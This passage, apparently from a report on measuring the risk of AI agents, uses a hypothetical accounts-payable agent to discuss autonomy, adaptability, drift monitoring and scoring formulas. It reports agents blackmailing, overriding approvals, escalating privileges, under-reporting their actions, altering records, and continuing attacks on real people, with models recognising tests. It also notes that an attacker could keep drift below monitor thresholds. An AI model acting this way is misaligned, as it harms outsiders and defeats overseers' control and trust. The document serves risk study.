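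OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, provides more counter-evidence. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, surveyed 53 open projects for building or running agents, using data from April. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, the number of security advisories (public notices of flaws) appeared tied to adoption and community activity, not only to autonomy.

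The table combines the advisory counts in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* with the autonomy labels and popularity figures in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026). GitHub stars are bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity. The last two projects are not among the five with the most advisories, each of which has at least 11.

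| Project | Autonomy | GitHub stars | Advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Semi-autonomous | 183,000 | 57 |
| Claude Code | Semi-autonomous | 110,000 | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Fully autonomous | 183,000 | 15 |
| browser-use | Fully autonomous | 80,000 | 11 or fewer |
| OpenHands | Fully autonomous | 71,000 | 11 or fewer |

The fully autonomous projects have fewer advisories, which contradicts the simple argument. Popularity doesn't fully explain the counts either, since n8n has nearly four times as many advisories as AutoGPT but about the same number of stars. n8n has also published more than 570 releases over six years, which gave people plenty of code to find flaws in. The autonomy labels are also uncertain. Help Net Security describes every project in the top five, including AutoGPT, as a semi-autonomous framework or a coding agent.

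The number of advisories is a poor measure of risk because it includes only flaws that somebody found and reported. A widely used and carefully examined product can therefore have more advisories than a dangerous one that nobody has checked. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which gives them many chances to notice a problem. An agent that deletes a database after being told to change nothing, as Replit's did, may also never lead to an advisory.

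The argument is therefore much more reliable for comparing two versions of one agent than for ranking different agents. If the company raised the accounts-payable agent's limit from €5,000 to €10,000 and changed nothing else, the most the agent could pay out unreviewed on an ordinary day would double, from €1 million to €2 million. The expected loss would rise by a smaller proportion if few invoices fell between the two limits, and would hardly rise at all if the clerk had never read those invoices.

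## Adaptability: what it means and how it is measured

When the company raises the accounts-payable agent's payment limit, it knows what it changed and when. The agent can also change without anyone deciding that it should, for instance by adding to its memory. Some scoring methods cover such changes under "adaptability", but people use that word for at least three things: coping with unplanned situations, learning from feedback and memory, and modifying one's own instructions, tools or code.

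### Coping, learning and self-modification

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues gave an early definition of adaptability as how well a system can "adapt and react to novel or unexpected circumstances". Their example is customer service, where a person can deal with an unprecedented request and a rule-based system can't. Adaptability in this sense means coping with a new situation, which doesn't require the person to learn anything or change as a result.

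Michael Bommarito and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean learning, or modifying behaviour in response to feedback. A model that handled every unusual invoice perfectly but never changed its behaviour would lack adaptation in this sense, though it would be highly adaptable in OpenAI's. In their definition of an agent, a system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives its surroundings and acts on them. It is fully agentic if it also works in repeated cycles, has a defined stopping condition and adapts. Liu and colleagues use this definition in the TrustX classification, the Responsible AI Institute's method for sorting agents into risk tiers.

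*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades adaptation as contextual, parametric or reflective, and counts a change as adaptation only if it maintains or improves the agent's performance toward its objective. This definition excludes changes that worsen performance, which a risk manager also needs to know about. Changes that improve performance can also be dangerous. For example, an agent told to pay invoices on time could improve its record by no longer checking the ledger.

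An agent can modify itself without changing its underlying model. Su and colleagues describe Reflexion, a system in which an agent evaluates its earlier failures and writes new prompts for itself. Other agents can write code, and if a company lets one edit its own configuration, the agent can add tools.

### Which kinds of adaptability raise risk

An agent that copes well with the unexpected can lower risk. Suppose a supplier sends a credit note for €900, meaning that it owes the company money. An agent that has only seen invoices might pay the €900, while one that copes well would recognise the document or ask a clerk. But the same flexibility lets an agent do things that nobody thought to test. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The Claude models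 that worked around restrictions on other people's websites were also coping with the unexpected, so an assessor should check whether an agent stops at obstacles as well as whether it gets past them.

Learning can make an agent more or less reliable, depending on the feedback. If a clerk corrects a misread invoice and the agent remembers the correction, it will make fewer mistakes, but it may treat its errors as confirmed if the clerk approves everything unread.

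Memory can also turn one mistake into many. Suppose the agent misreads 1% of invoices and a supplier bills every week. Without memory, the agent would misread one of that supplier's invoices about every two years on average. If it once stores a false note that the supplier bills in dollars, it could get all 52 of the next year's payments wrong. Su and colleagues call this kind of change "memory drift" and give the example of invented facts that influence later reasoning.

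Self-modification raises risk the most, because an agent that can change its own set-up may be able to remove its controls. If the €5,000 limit appears only in instructions that the agent can edit, the agent could delete it while trying to reduce late payments. Self-modification could also repair a fault, but the company would not have tested the modified agent. It is safer to let the agent propose changes to its instructions and have a person approve them.

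In the TrustX classification, an agent's memory affects its risk tier, but its adaptation property does not. An agent with long-term memory gets the top rating for persistence, and one top rating is enough to put it in the highest tier. The accounts-payable agent would be in that tier even if it never learned anything from what it stored.

### The agency-risk index

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose a score that counts adaptability directly. MI9 is a framework for supervising agents while they run, and most of its authors worked in model risk management at the bank Barclays. Its agency-risk index has three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability and continuity, which means keeping information and state between sessions. Each dimension has four criteria, rated from 0 to 3, so the most an agent can get in one dimension is 12 points. The index is the average of the three dimensions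 after dividing each by 12:

index = ⅓ × (autonomy ÷ 12 + adaptability ÷ 12 + continuity ÷ 12)

The resulting score lies between 0 and 1. Agents scoring up to 0.25 have "basic agency", those up to 0.50 are semi-agentic, those up to 0.75 are highly capable, and the rest are fully agentic. Higher tiers get more frequent monitoring and more of the framework's controls. With illustrative ratings, the accounts-payable agent would score as follows.

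| Dimension | Ratings | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Multi-step planning 2, goal management 0, use of resources 1, decision authority 2 | 5 |
| Adaptability | Changing strategy 0, learning from performance 1, response to the environment 1, adapting to whom it deals with 0 | 2 |
| Continuity | Memory 2, continuity between sessions 2, complexity of state 1, accumulated knowledge 1 | 6 |

The index is 13 ÷ 36, or 0.36, so the agent is semi-agentic. If the agent began experimenting to invent its own strategies for paying invoices, its rating for changing strategy would rise from 0 to 3 and its index to 0.44, which is still semi-agentic. A finance director would probably consider that a much bigger change than the index reflects.

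Wang and colleagues weight the dimensions equally because they think each needs a different kind of oversight. They point out that a highly autonomous agent that never adapts poses different risks from a highly adaptive one with no memory. But if the first scored 12 points for autonomy, the second scored 12 for adaptability, and neither scored any elsewhere, both would get 0.33 overall. A company that uses the index should keep the three separate scores, since they show which kind of oversight the agent needs.

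The index also combines different meanings of adaptability. Its adaptability ratings cover coping (responding to the environment) and learning (from performance), but it counts memory under continuity and the creation of new goals under autonomy. Coping and learning can only add points, so an agent that handles a credit note sensibly could rate as riskier than one that mistakenly pays it. AIVSS, OWASP's severity score for flaws in agents, does rate persistence and self-modification separately.

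There is little evidence that the index works. Wang and colleagues tested all of MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the governance logs and judged the results. Wang and colleagues accept that the framework needs testing on live systems. The experiment didn't compare the index with actual losses or test MI9 without it, so the detection rate is not evidence that the index's tiers are reliable.

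### When a score stops applying

A risk score describes an agent on the day of the assessment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their score is a "static snapshot" and recommend repeating the assessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change. Narayanan and Nagaraj add two more triggers for reassessment: changes to the agent's instructions and changes to its underlying model. The table applies all these triggers to the accounts-payable agent and includes memory as another.

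| Event | Example | Where the company would see it |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent gets a web browser | Its configuration file |
| New permission | It can now edit the supplier list | The access records |
| New model version | The provider replaces the model that reads invoices | The provider's version number |
| Edited instructions | Someone tells it to prioritise early-payment discounts | A changed fingerprint of the text |
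| New use | The finance team gives it staff expenses to pay as well | Perhaps nowhere, unless the team reports it |
| Accumulated memory | It has stored 3,000 notes about suppliers | Nowhere, because no single change happened |

MI9 is meant to handle some of this by recalculating the index. In one of its examples, a customer-service agent starts rewriting refund policies during live chats, so its index rises to 0.71 and the framework increases monitoring. The figure is only an illustration, because whole-number ratings can give 0.69 or 0.72 but not 0.71. Recalculating is still a good idea if something alerts the company to the new behaviour.

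Narayanan and Nagaraj's software would compare the stored fingerprint of an agent's instructions with the text in use and suspend the agent if they didn't match. It would run this check at every run for the riskiest agents, daily for the middle tier and weekly for the safest. The check catches edits to the instructions, but a note in memory can influence the model just as much without changing the fingerprint.

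The company should therefore test regularly whether changes in the agent's memory have affected its work. It could keep a copy of the accounts-payable agent with its original memory and give both versions the same 200 test invoices every month. If the working agent's errors rose from two to ten while the copy still made two, memory would be the likely cause. If both made ten, the company should check the model or the tools instead. Monthly testing may be too infrequent for an agent that makes thousands of payments a month, but the test is small enough to run more often.

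### Measuring drift in an agent's reasoning

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a continuous measure. They argue that conventional monitoring, which checks whether a model's outputs have changed, can miss a change in how an agent reaches them. In their example, an agent still approves 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons, which an attacker might exploit. Their measure uses the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Here, one such text is called a trace.

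The calculation has four steps:

1. A separate language model, which must stay the same throughout, converts each trace into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The simulation used 128 numbers per trace and scaled each vector to a length of 1.
2. The software averages the vectors from the agent's validation tests and scales the result to a length of 1. This baseline, g, is what Narayanan and Nagaraj call the Golden Path.
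3. It averages the vectors from the most recent traces in live use, 100 of them in the simulation, to get p.
4. It calculates the cosine distance between the two, D = 1 − (g · p) ÷ (|g| × |p|).

The dot in g · p means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. D is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

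The baseline needs at least 500 traces for an agent in the riskiest tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the safest. The tests must cover the agent's documented tasks, including unusual and hostile inputs, and the traces must not vary too much. People must read at least 10% of the traces and mark the reasoning as acceptable. Each new model version would require at least 500 new traces for an agent in the riskiest tier, with at least 50 read by hand.

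### The threshold and the response

Even an unchanged agent will rarely have a distance of exactly 0, because invoices vary from day to day. To find out how much of the distance is due to chance, Narayanan and Nagaraj use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from existing data. For a top-tier agent, the software draws 500 traces from the validation set, returning each before drawing the next, and averages them. It then draws and averages another 100 in the same way and records the distance between the two averages. After 1,000 repetitions, it sets the threshold, δ, at the distance that only 5% of the results exceed. The suggested share is 1% for the middle tier and 10% for the safest.

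If the distance is above δ but no more than 1.5δ, the agent gets a soft flag and keeps working while a person reads a sample of its recent traces. If the distance is above 1.5δ, the agent gets a hard flag, and the system quarantines it, blocks the agents that depend on it, and requires it to pass the full set of validation tests before it can return. The same happens if nobody resolves a soft flag within two days for agents in the riskiest tier, five days in the middle tier or 14 days in the safest. With a single threshold, the company would have to choose between shutting down healthy agents and reacting late to faulty ones.

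Suppose each trace had two numbers instead of 128, and the validation tests produced two traces, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.8, 0), which scales to a baseline of (1, 0). Suppose δ is 0.02, about the value for top-tier agents in the simulation, so a hard flag requires a distance above 0.03.

| Week | Average of recent traces, scaled to length 1 | Distance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
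| 1 | (0.990, 0.141) | 1 − 0.990 = 0.010 | None |
| 2 | (0.976, 0.218) | 1 − 0.976 = 0.024 | Soft flag |
| 3 | (0.960, 0.280) | 1 − 0.960 = 0.040 | Hard flag |

For the accounts-payable agent, 100 traces would cover half a day's payments. If the company checked each half-day separately, it should expect a false alarm about once every two weeks even if the agent never changed. That seems manageable for one agent, but less so for 50 agents. During the two days allowed for resolving a soft flag, the agent could make another 400 payments.

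### Why the simpler calibration failed

Narayanan and Nagaraj tried a more obvious way to set the threshold, splitting the 500 validation traces into two halves and measuring the difference between their averages. Unchanged top-tier agents then exceeded the threshold about 90% of the time, although the target was 5%.

The cause is sample size. An average of 100 traces is noisier than an average of 250, so the live average tends to be further from the baseline than the two halves are from each other. The expected distance is roughly proportional to the sum of one divided by each sample size. That sum is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the real comparison, which is 50% higher.

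A 50% difference is enough to cause false alarms 90% of the time because the total distance varies little from one sample to the next. Each vector has 128 numbers, so the random differences largely even out. Assuming the noise is the same in every direction, a rough calculation puts the 5% threshold only about 20% above the average distance between the halves. An unchanged agent whose typical distance is 50% above that average will exceed the threshold nearly every time. The bootstrap avoids this because it uses the same sample sizes as the live comparison.

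With the corrected threshold, the simulation's ten unchanged agents had distances between about 0.6 and 0.9 times δ, and the seven altered ones between 3.3 and 8.3 times δ. The gap is wide because the researchers made the artificial drift large, so the simulation does not show how the measure would perform on a real agent that changed gradually.

Averaging also hides rare changes. Suppose a false note in memory affected two of the accounts-payable agent's 100 most recent payments, and the agent's reasoning about those two was completely unlike the baseline. They would add only about 0.0002 to the distance, a hundredth of the threshold, yet both payments could go to a fraudster. Conversely, a harmless month-end batch of 100 similar invoices could trigger an alarm, because the bootstrap treats live traces as random draws from the validation set. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real work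 may not arrive at random, and that an attacker who knew the baseline could try to keep the distance below the threshold.

### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

The measure depends on what the agent writes about its reasoning, which may not reflect what the model computes. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite earlier experiments in which features of the input influenced models' answers without appearing in their explanations. The faithfulness of the explanations also varied with the task and the model's size.

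They reply that the measure is only a proxy. An agent working normally on familiar tasks is unlikely to show a large and lasting shift in what it writes, so such a shift is worth investigating even if the text is an imperfect account of the computation. They want companies to use the measure alongside tests of the agent's outputs and behaviour.

Drift in an agent's written reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of drift is no reassurance. Narayanan and Nagaraj call this drift a "necessary-but-not-sufficient signal", but it isn't necessary if a model can change its reasons without changing its explanation. Their credit agent, for example, could start approving applications for new reasons while still writing the old ones.

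MI9's drift detector relies less on explanations because it also tracks which tools an agent uses, in what order and how often. It keeps a separate baseline for each goal, so an agent doesn't trigger an alarm merely by switching tasks. When an agent declares a new goal, the detector adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour fits that goal. It compares patterns of events using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns and, on the usual scale, 1 for patterns with nothing in common.

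Suppose the accounts-payable agent used to check the ledger before every payment and now checks it before only 90% of them. The divergence for that one behaviour would be about 0.05. That figure would mean little to most finance managers, but they would easily understand that the agent had made 20 of the day's 200 payments without checking whether the company owed the money.

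## Putting a number on possible misalignment

Suppose monitoring shows that the accounts-payable agent made 20 payments without checking the ledger. It may have misread an error message, followed an instruction hidden in an email, or skipped the check to finish sooner. The count would be 20 in each case, but only the last is misalignment. For risk scoring, misalignment means that an agent pursues something other than what its operators intend, without an attacker causing it.

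The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a broader definition. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it is given. An agent that often misreads invoices could count as misaligned in that sense. The narrower definition suits a risk register better, because a company fixes misread invoices and disregarded rules in different ways.

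### Error, manipulation, ambiguity and misalignment

Suppose a €7,000 invoice needs a clerk's approval, but the approval service returns an error. The agent should stop and tell someone. Instead, it sends the money. There are at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | What to correct before a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent mistook the error message for an approval | State plainly that nobody has approved the payment |
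| Manipulation | A forged email said that the company had suspended approvals | Remove the email |
| Ambiguous instruction | The instructions said to pay urgent invoices without delay | State that approval comes before speed |
| Misalignment | The agent noted that the approval was missing and paid anyway to finish the task | Nothing |

These cases look the same on a bank statement, and the agent's explanation may be wrong. A better method is to rerun the task several times on a copy of the agent with simulated payments, correcting one possible cause at a time. If the agent stops making the payment once it is told plainly that nobody approved it, the original failure was probably an error. If it still pays after the company has corrected every other possible cause, misalignment is the best remaining explanation.

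Misalignment in this sense doesn't require a hostile goal. The company wanted the invoice paid only if a clerk approved it, but the agent pursued payment regardless of approval.

### How registers treat it

The GovTech framework files misalignment under "agent failure", together with poor performance and unreliability. AI-GRACE similarly puts bad reasoning and unauthorised attempts in one domain. If a company following either framework gives the whole group one likelihood rating, it may hide two opposite trends. A more capable model will probably misread fewer invoices, but it may also be better at finding a way around a failed approval step. The company should therefore write separate entries for poor performance and misalignment, which the GovTech framework allows.

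Scores for software flaws, such as OWASP's AIVSS, have to start from a flaw, so they don't fit well when an agent misuses permissions it is supposed to have and no attacker is involved. An assessor could treat the lack of a hard payment limit as the flaw, but the score would then rate the missing control rather than how often the agent disregards its instructions.

### Violation rate times severity

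A company can estimate this tendency by giving a copy of the agent many test tasks and recording how often it breaks a rule and how much harm each violation would do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combine the two in a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of the violations

The safety score is 1 minus the result, so an agent that never breaks a rule scores 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task contains several violations, only the worst counts.

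Suppose the accounts-payable agent breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 test payments. Six of the violations are low severity, three are medium and one is high. Their average severity is 0.4, so the risk is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 and the safety score is 0.996. An agent with only four violations, all of high severity, would get the same score, although most finance directors would worry about it more. The company should therefore report the rate and the severities separately. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other qualities could hide a rare catastrophe.

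*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) rates an agent's actions from 0 to 3, with 3 the safest. It gives 1 point both for a likely mild harm and for a possible severe one, so the two can't be told apart from the score.

The formula is sound, but it doesn't measure misalignment specifically. Rabanser and colleagues say they don't evaluate value alignment or attacks, and they use "safety" to mean only that failures do limited harm. In their tests of customer-service agents, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is usually a mistake rather than a sign of misalignment. A company would have to work out the cause of each violation before reporting a misalignment rate.

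### What a clean test result shows

Even if the agent completes 1,000 independent test payments without a violation, entering its violation rate as zero would be wrong. An agent that broke a rule in 0.1% of payments would still have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

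(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The result is therefore compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.3%. At 200 payments a day, that means up to 0.6 violations a day, or three in a five-day week. These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero.

Dividing 3 by the number of tests without a violation gives almost the same answer, which makes it easy to work out how many tests are needed. To lower the ceiling to one violation a month, or one in 4,000 payments, the company would need about 12,000 such tests.

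The calculation fails if the tests are not independent. If the company used 100 invoices ten times each, an agent that handled an invoice safely once would probably do so again. If repeats always gave the same result, the 1,000 tests would provide only as much evidence as 100, and the ceiling would be about 3%, or six violations a day.

### Tests in simulated workplaces

In the best-known early experiment, a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options, so the figure shows that a model could behave this way but is weak evidence of how often it would in an ordinary office.

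The models in that study are now old, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but that progress is hard to interpret. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained that it wasn't publishing full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an expanded version of the tests because its responses often mentioned that it was being tested. A later Anthropic study examined a broader range of simulated deployments and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Because the researchers were searching for failures, their examples are useful for writing new tests but can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

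*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the broken approval step. The researchers gave agents ordinary computer tasks and introduced faults such as missing files, unavailable web pages and refused permissions, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent did something the researchers classed as unsafe at medium or high severity, such as searching unrelated files, emailing strangers or weakening a security setting. The agents mentioned only about half of these actions in their final reports.

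In one task, agents were asked to summarise a file they had no permission to read. Agents running on GPT-5 gave themselves greater privileges 22 times in 72 runs. The test computer allowed this without a password, so the agents were using a power they technically had.

The 65% is not a misalignment rate either. The instruction in that case was ambiguous, because some users might have wanted the agent to use those privileges. In another run, the agent made an error when it mistook a web page for the missing dataset and reported meaningless findings. A language model also did most of the classification, though its labels closely matched those of human experts on a sample.

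Five of the 13 types of unsafe behaviour became more common as OpenAI's models became more capable, which supports keeping misalignment separate from incompetence in a risk register. The operator's settings can also affect an agent's behaviour. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped when it met a network block, but then worked around it because the operator had set it to continue until it reached its goal.

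### The AISI investigation

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, the test conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

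Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it had simply been mistaken, the attack would look more like an error than misalignment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the task with simulated tools. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of earlier work that the model received, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

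After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually told the researchers, when they asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model used "motivated reasoning", accepting poor arguments that let it finish the task. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported that conclusion. This is good evidence of bias, but the researchers had little information about the model's training and could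 only infer the cause.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued with an attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on how the question was worded. Still, a company should not estimate how often its agent will break rules by asking it whether it would bypass an approval step.

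Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
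| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither model attacked in any run, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work, so it might attack more often where attacking was easier. Either model could still attack at a low rate. The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 repeated the same 100 scenarios three times, so the 95% upper bound on its attack rate is between about 1% and 3%, depending on how closely the repeats resembled each other.

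The 8% figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of space for text.

### Models that recognise a test

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were more likely to suspect that they were taking an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

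In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of runs when it wrote that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test.

Recognising a simulation can also raise the measured rate, because a model may take risks it would avoid if it thought real people could suffer. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its measured rate of 32% could therefore be higher than its rate in real work, although the attacks still broke its instructions.

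Evaluators can exclude the test runs in which the agent says it suspects a test. If the accounts-payable agent said so in 600 of its 1,000 clean runs, the other 400 would give a ceiling of about 0.75%, or 1.5 violations a day instead of 0.6. This correction is incomplete because a model can recognise a test without saying so. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, but it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs.

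Developers can also make sure that a model does not recognise a test from its training data. In one set of experiments, Anthropic used models that it had pretrained before publishing the blackmail study, so they could not have learned the scenario from that study.

AISI's researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because models can mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI reported that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. If the accounts-payable agent made this mistake with the same share of its payments, it would treat one or two real payments a day as simulated.

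### From a test rate to the company's own rate

Even an agent that never recognised a test could behave differently at work than in testing, because researchers design scenarios to provoke failures. Jha and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 65% of runs with a fault. In 406 successful runs without a fault, they found one action of medium severity and none of high severity. A company would greatly overstate its risk if it applied the 65% to all its payments, and would understate it if it tested only without faults.

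The company can correct for this by multiplying the rate of unsafe responses to a fault by how often faults occur. If 1% of the agent's 200 daily payments run into a fault, and the agent responds unsafely to 65% of those, it would take 1.3 unsafe actions a day. If only 0.1% ran into a fault, it would take about one unsafe action every eight days. The 65% comes from other tasks and older models, so the company would have to replace it with results from its own tests. It can count the faults in its own logs.

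Reid and colleagues recommend combining evidence from several methods, such as simulations, live data and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, because no single method is reliable enough. Live data is especially useful for checking the approval rule. Each night, the company could compare every payment above €5,000 with the clerk's approvals. Any payment without an approval would be a violation, whatever the agent had reported, and nobody would have to guess whether the agent had recognised a test. But this comparison detects only violations of rules that somebody thought to check, and only after the company has paid.

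A new model version can make the estimate obsolete. In AISI's simulated security challenges, GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared attacks on outsiders but never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs, which gives a ceiling of 0.6% for attempted delivery if the runs were independent. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted delivery in 7% of runs. A company that kept the old figure after its provider switched models would have understated that risk more than tenfold.

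The obvious remedy is to repeat the tests for every new version, which need not be expensive. Jha and colleagues paid an average of $0.18 to $2.38 per run, depending on the model. At those prices, 1,000 tests would cost $180 to $2,380, and the 12,000 needed for a ceiling of one violation a month would cost about $2,200 to $28,600. Writing thousands of realistic and sufficiently different invoices, and having people check the doubtful results, would probably cost more than running the tests.

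## Scoring a whole agent: products, maxima and weighted sums

Testing one agent for rule violations can take thousands of runs, so a company with 50 agents needs a quicker way to decide which to examine first. Several organisations have published scores for this purpose. An assessor rates a few properties of the agent, such as its autonomy and the systems it can reach, and a formula combines the ratings. None of the scores in this section includes a measured failure rate, so they mostly describe how much harm an agent could do.

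The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose an assessor rates four properties of two agents from 1 to 3.

| Agent | Ratings | Product | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 2 | 2.0 |

B is the riskier agent by the product and the average, but A is riskier by the maximum. If A's score of 3 means that it can send any amount of money to anyone, a finance director would want to hear about A first. If the 3 means only that A has a long memory, B probably deserves more attention.

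### Multiplying: CBRA

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) starts from the worst thing that could happen if an AI system made a mistake or someone misused it. The Alliance is a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and in its announcement the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) credits the method to a council of chief information security officers. It is aimed mainly at companies assessing AI bought from vendors, but the formula works for any agent:

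risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact radius

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. Impact radius is the most harm that one bad event could plausibly cause. In condensed form, the scales are:

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Convenience or nonessential analysis | Affects customers, productivity or routine controls, with workable fallbacks | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it |
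| Autonomy | Makes recommendations that a person reviews | Takes bounded actions under approvals, rate limits or policies | Chains tools, starts other agents or adapts between sessions |
| Permissions | Narrow, read-only access to non-sensitive data | Targeted changes, or reading sensitive data under close control | Changes live systems or policies, or acts as other users |
| Impact radius | Isolation and easy rollback limit any single event | No description | Damage spreads widely or quickly and is hard to undo |

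One of the published examples contains an error. A tool that suggests content to marketers is rated 1 on everything and correctly scores 1. An agent that can change access policies in a live system scores 48, but its ratings are 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54. No four ratings from 1 to 3 can give 48. The text describes a five-point scale, on which 48 is possible (4 × 3 × 2 × 2, for instance), and the same figure appeared two weeks earlier in a preview of the method, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), so the 48 may be left over from a draft. The highest possible score is 81 on a three-point scale and 625 on a five-point one, so a company has to know which scale an assessor used before it can interpret a score.

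For the accounts-payable agent, criticality is 3 because the guidance is to raise the rating for systems that control payments. It would otherwise probably be 2, since clerks could pay suppliers by hand. Autonomy is 2 because of the €5,000 approval limit, though the agent's memory is a reason to rate it higher. Permissions are 3 because the agent sends money through a live system. Impact radius is 2 because the damage would be hard to undo but would mostly stay within supplier payments. The score is 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36.

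### What one step does to a product

Lowering one rating by a step has a large effect on the accounts-payable agent's score.

| Rating lowered | Calculation | Score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 | 36 | |
| Criticality, from 3 to 2 | 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 | 24 | 33% |
| Autonomy, from 2 to 1 | 3 × 1 × 3 × 2 | 18 | 50% |
| Permissions, from 3 to 2 | 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 24 | 33% |
| Impact radius, from 2 to 1 | 3 × 2 × 3 × 1 | 18 | 50% |

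Lowering one rating from 3 to 2 cuts the score by a third, and lowering it from 2 to 1 cuts the score by half, whatever the other ratings are. The Cloud Security Alliance presents this as an advantage, because "small improvements" to an agent's guardrails or permissions can greatly reduce the total. But the size of the reduction depends on the numbers chosen for the scale. If the three levels were numbered 1, 10 and 100, either step would cut the score by 90%.

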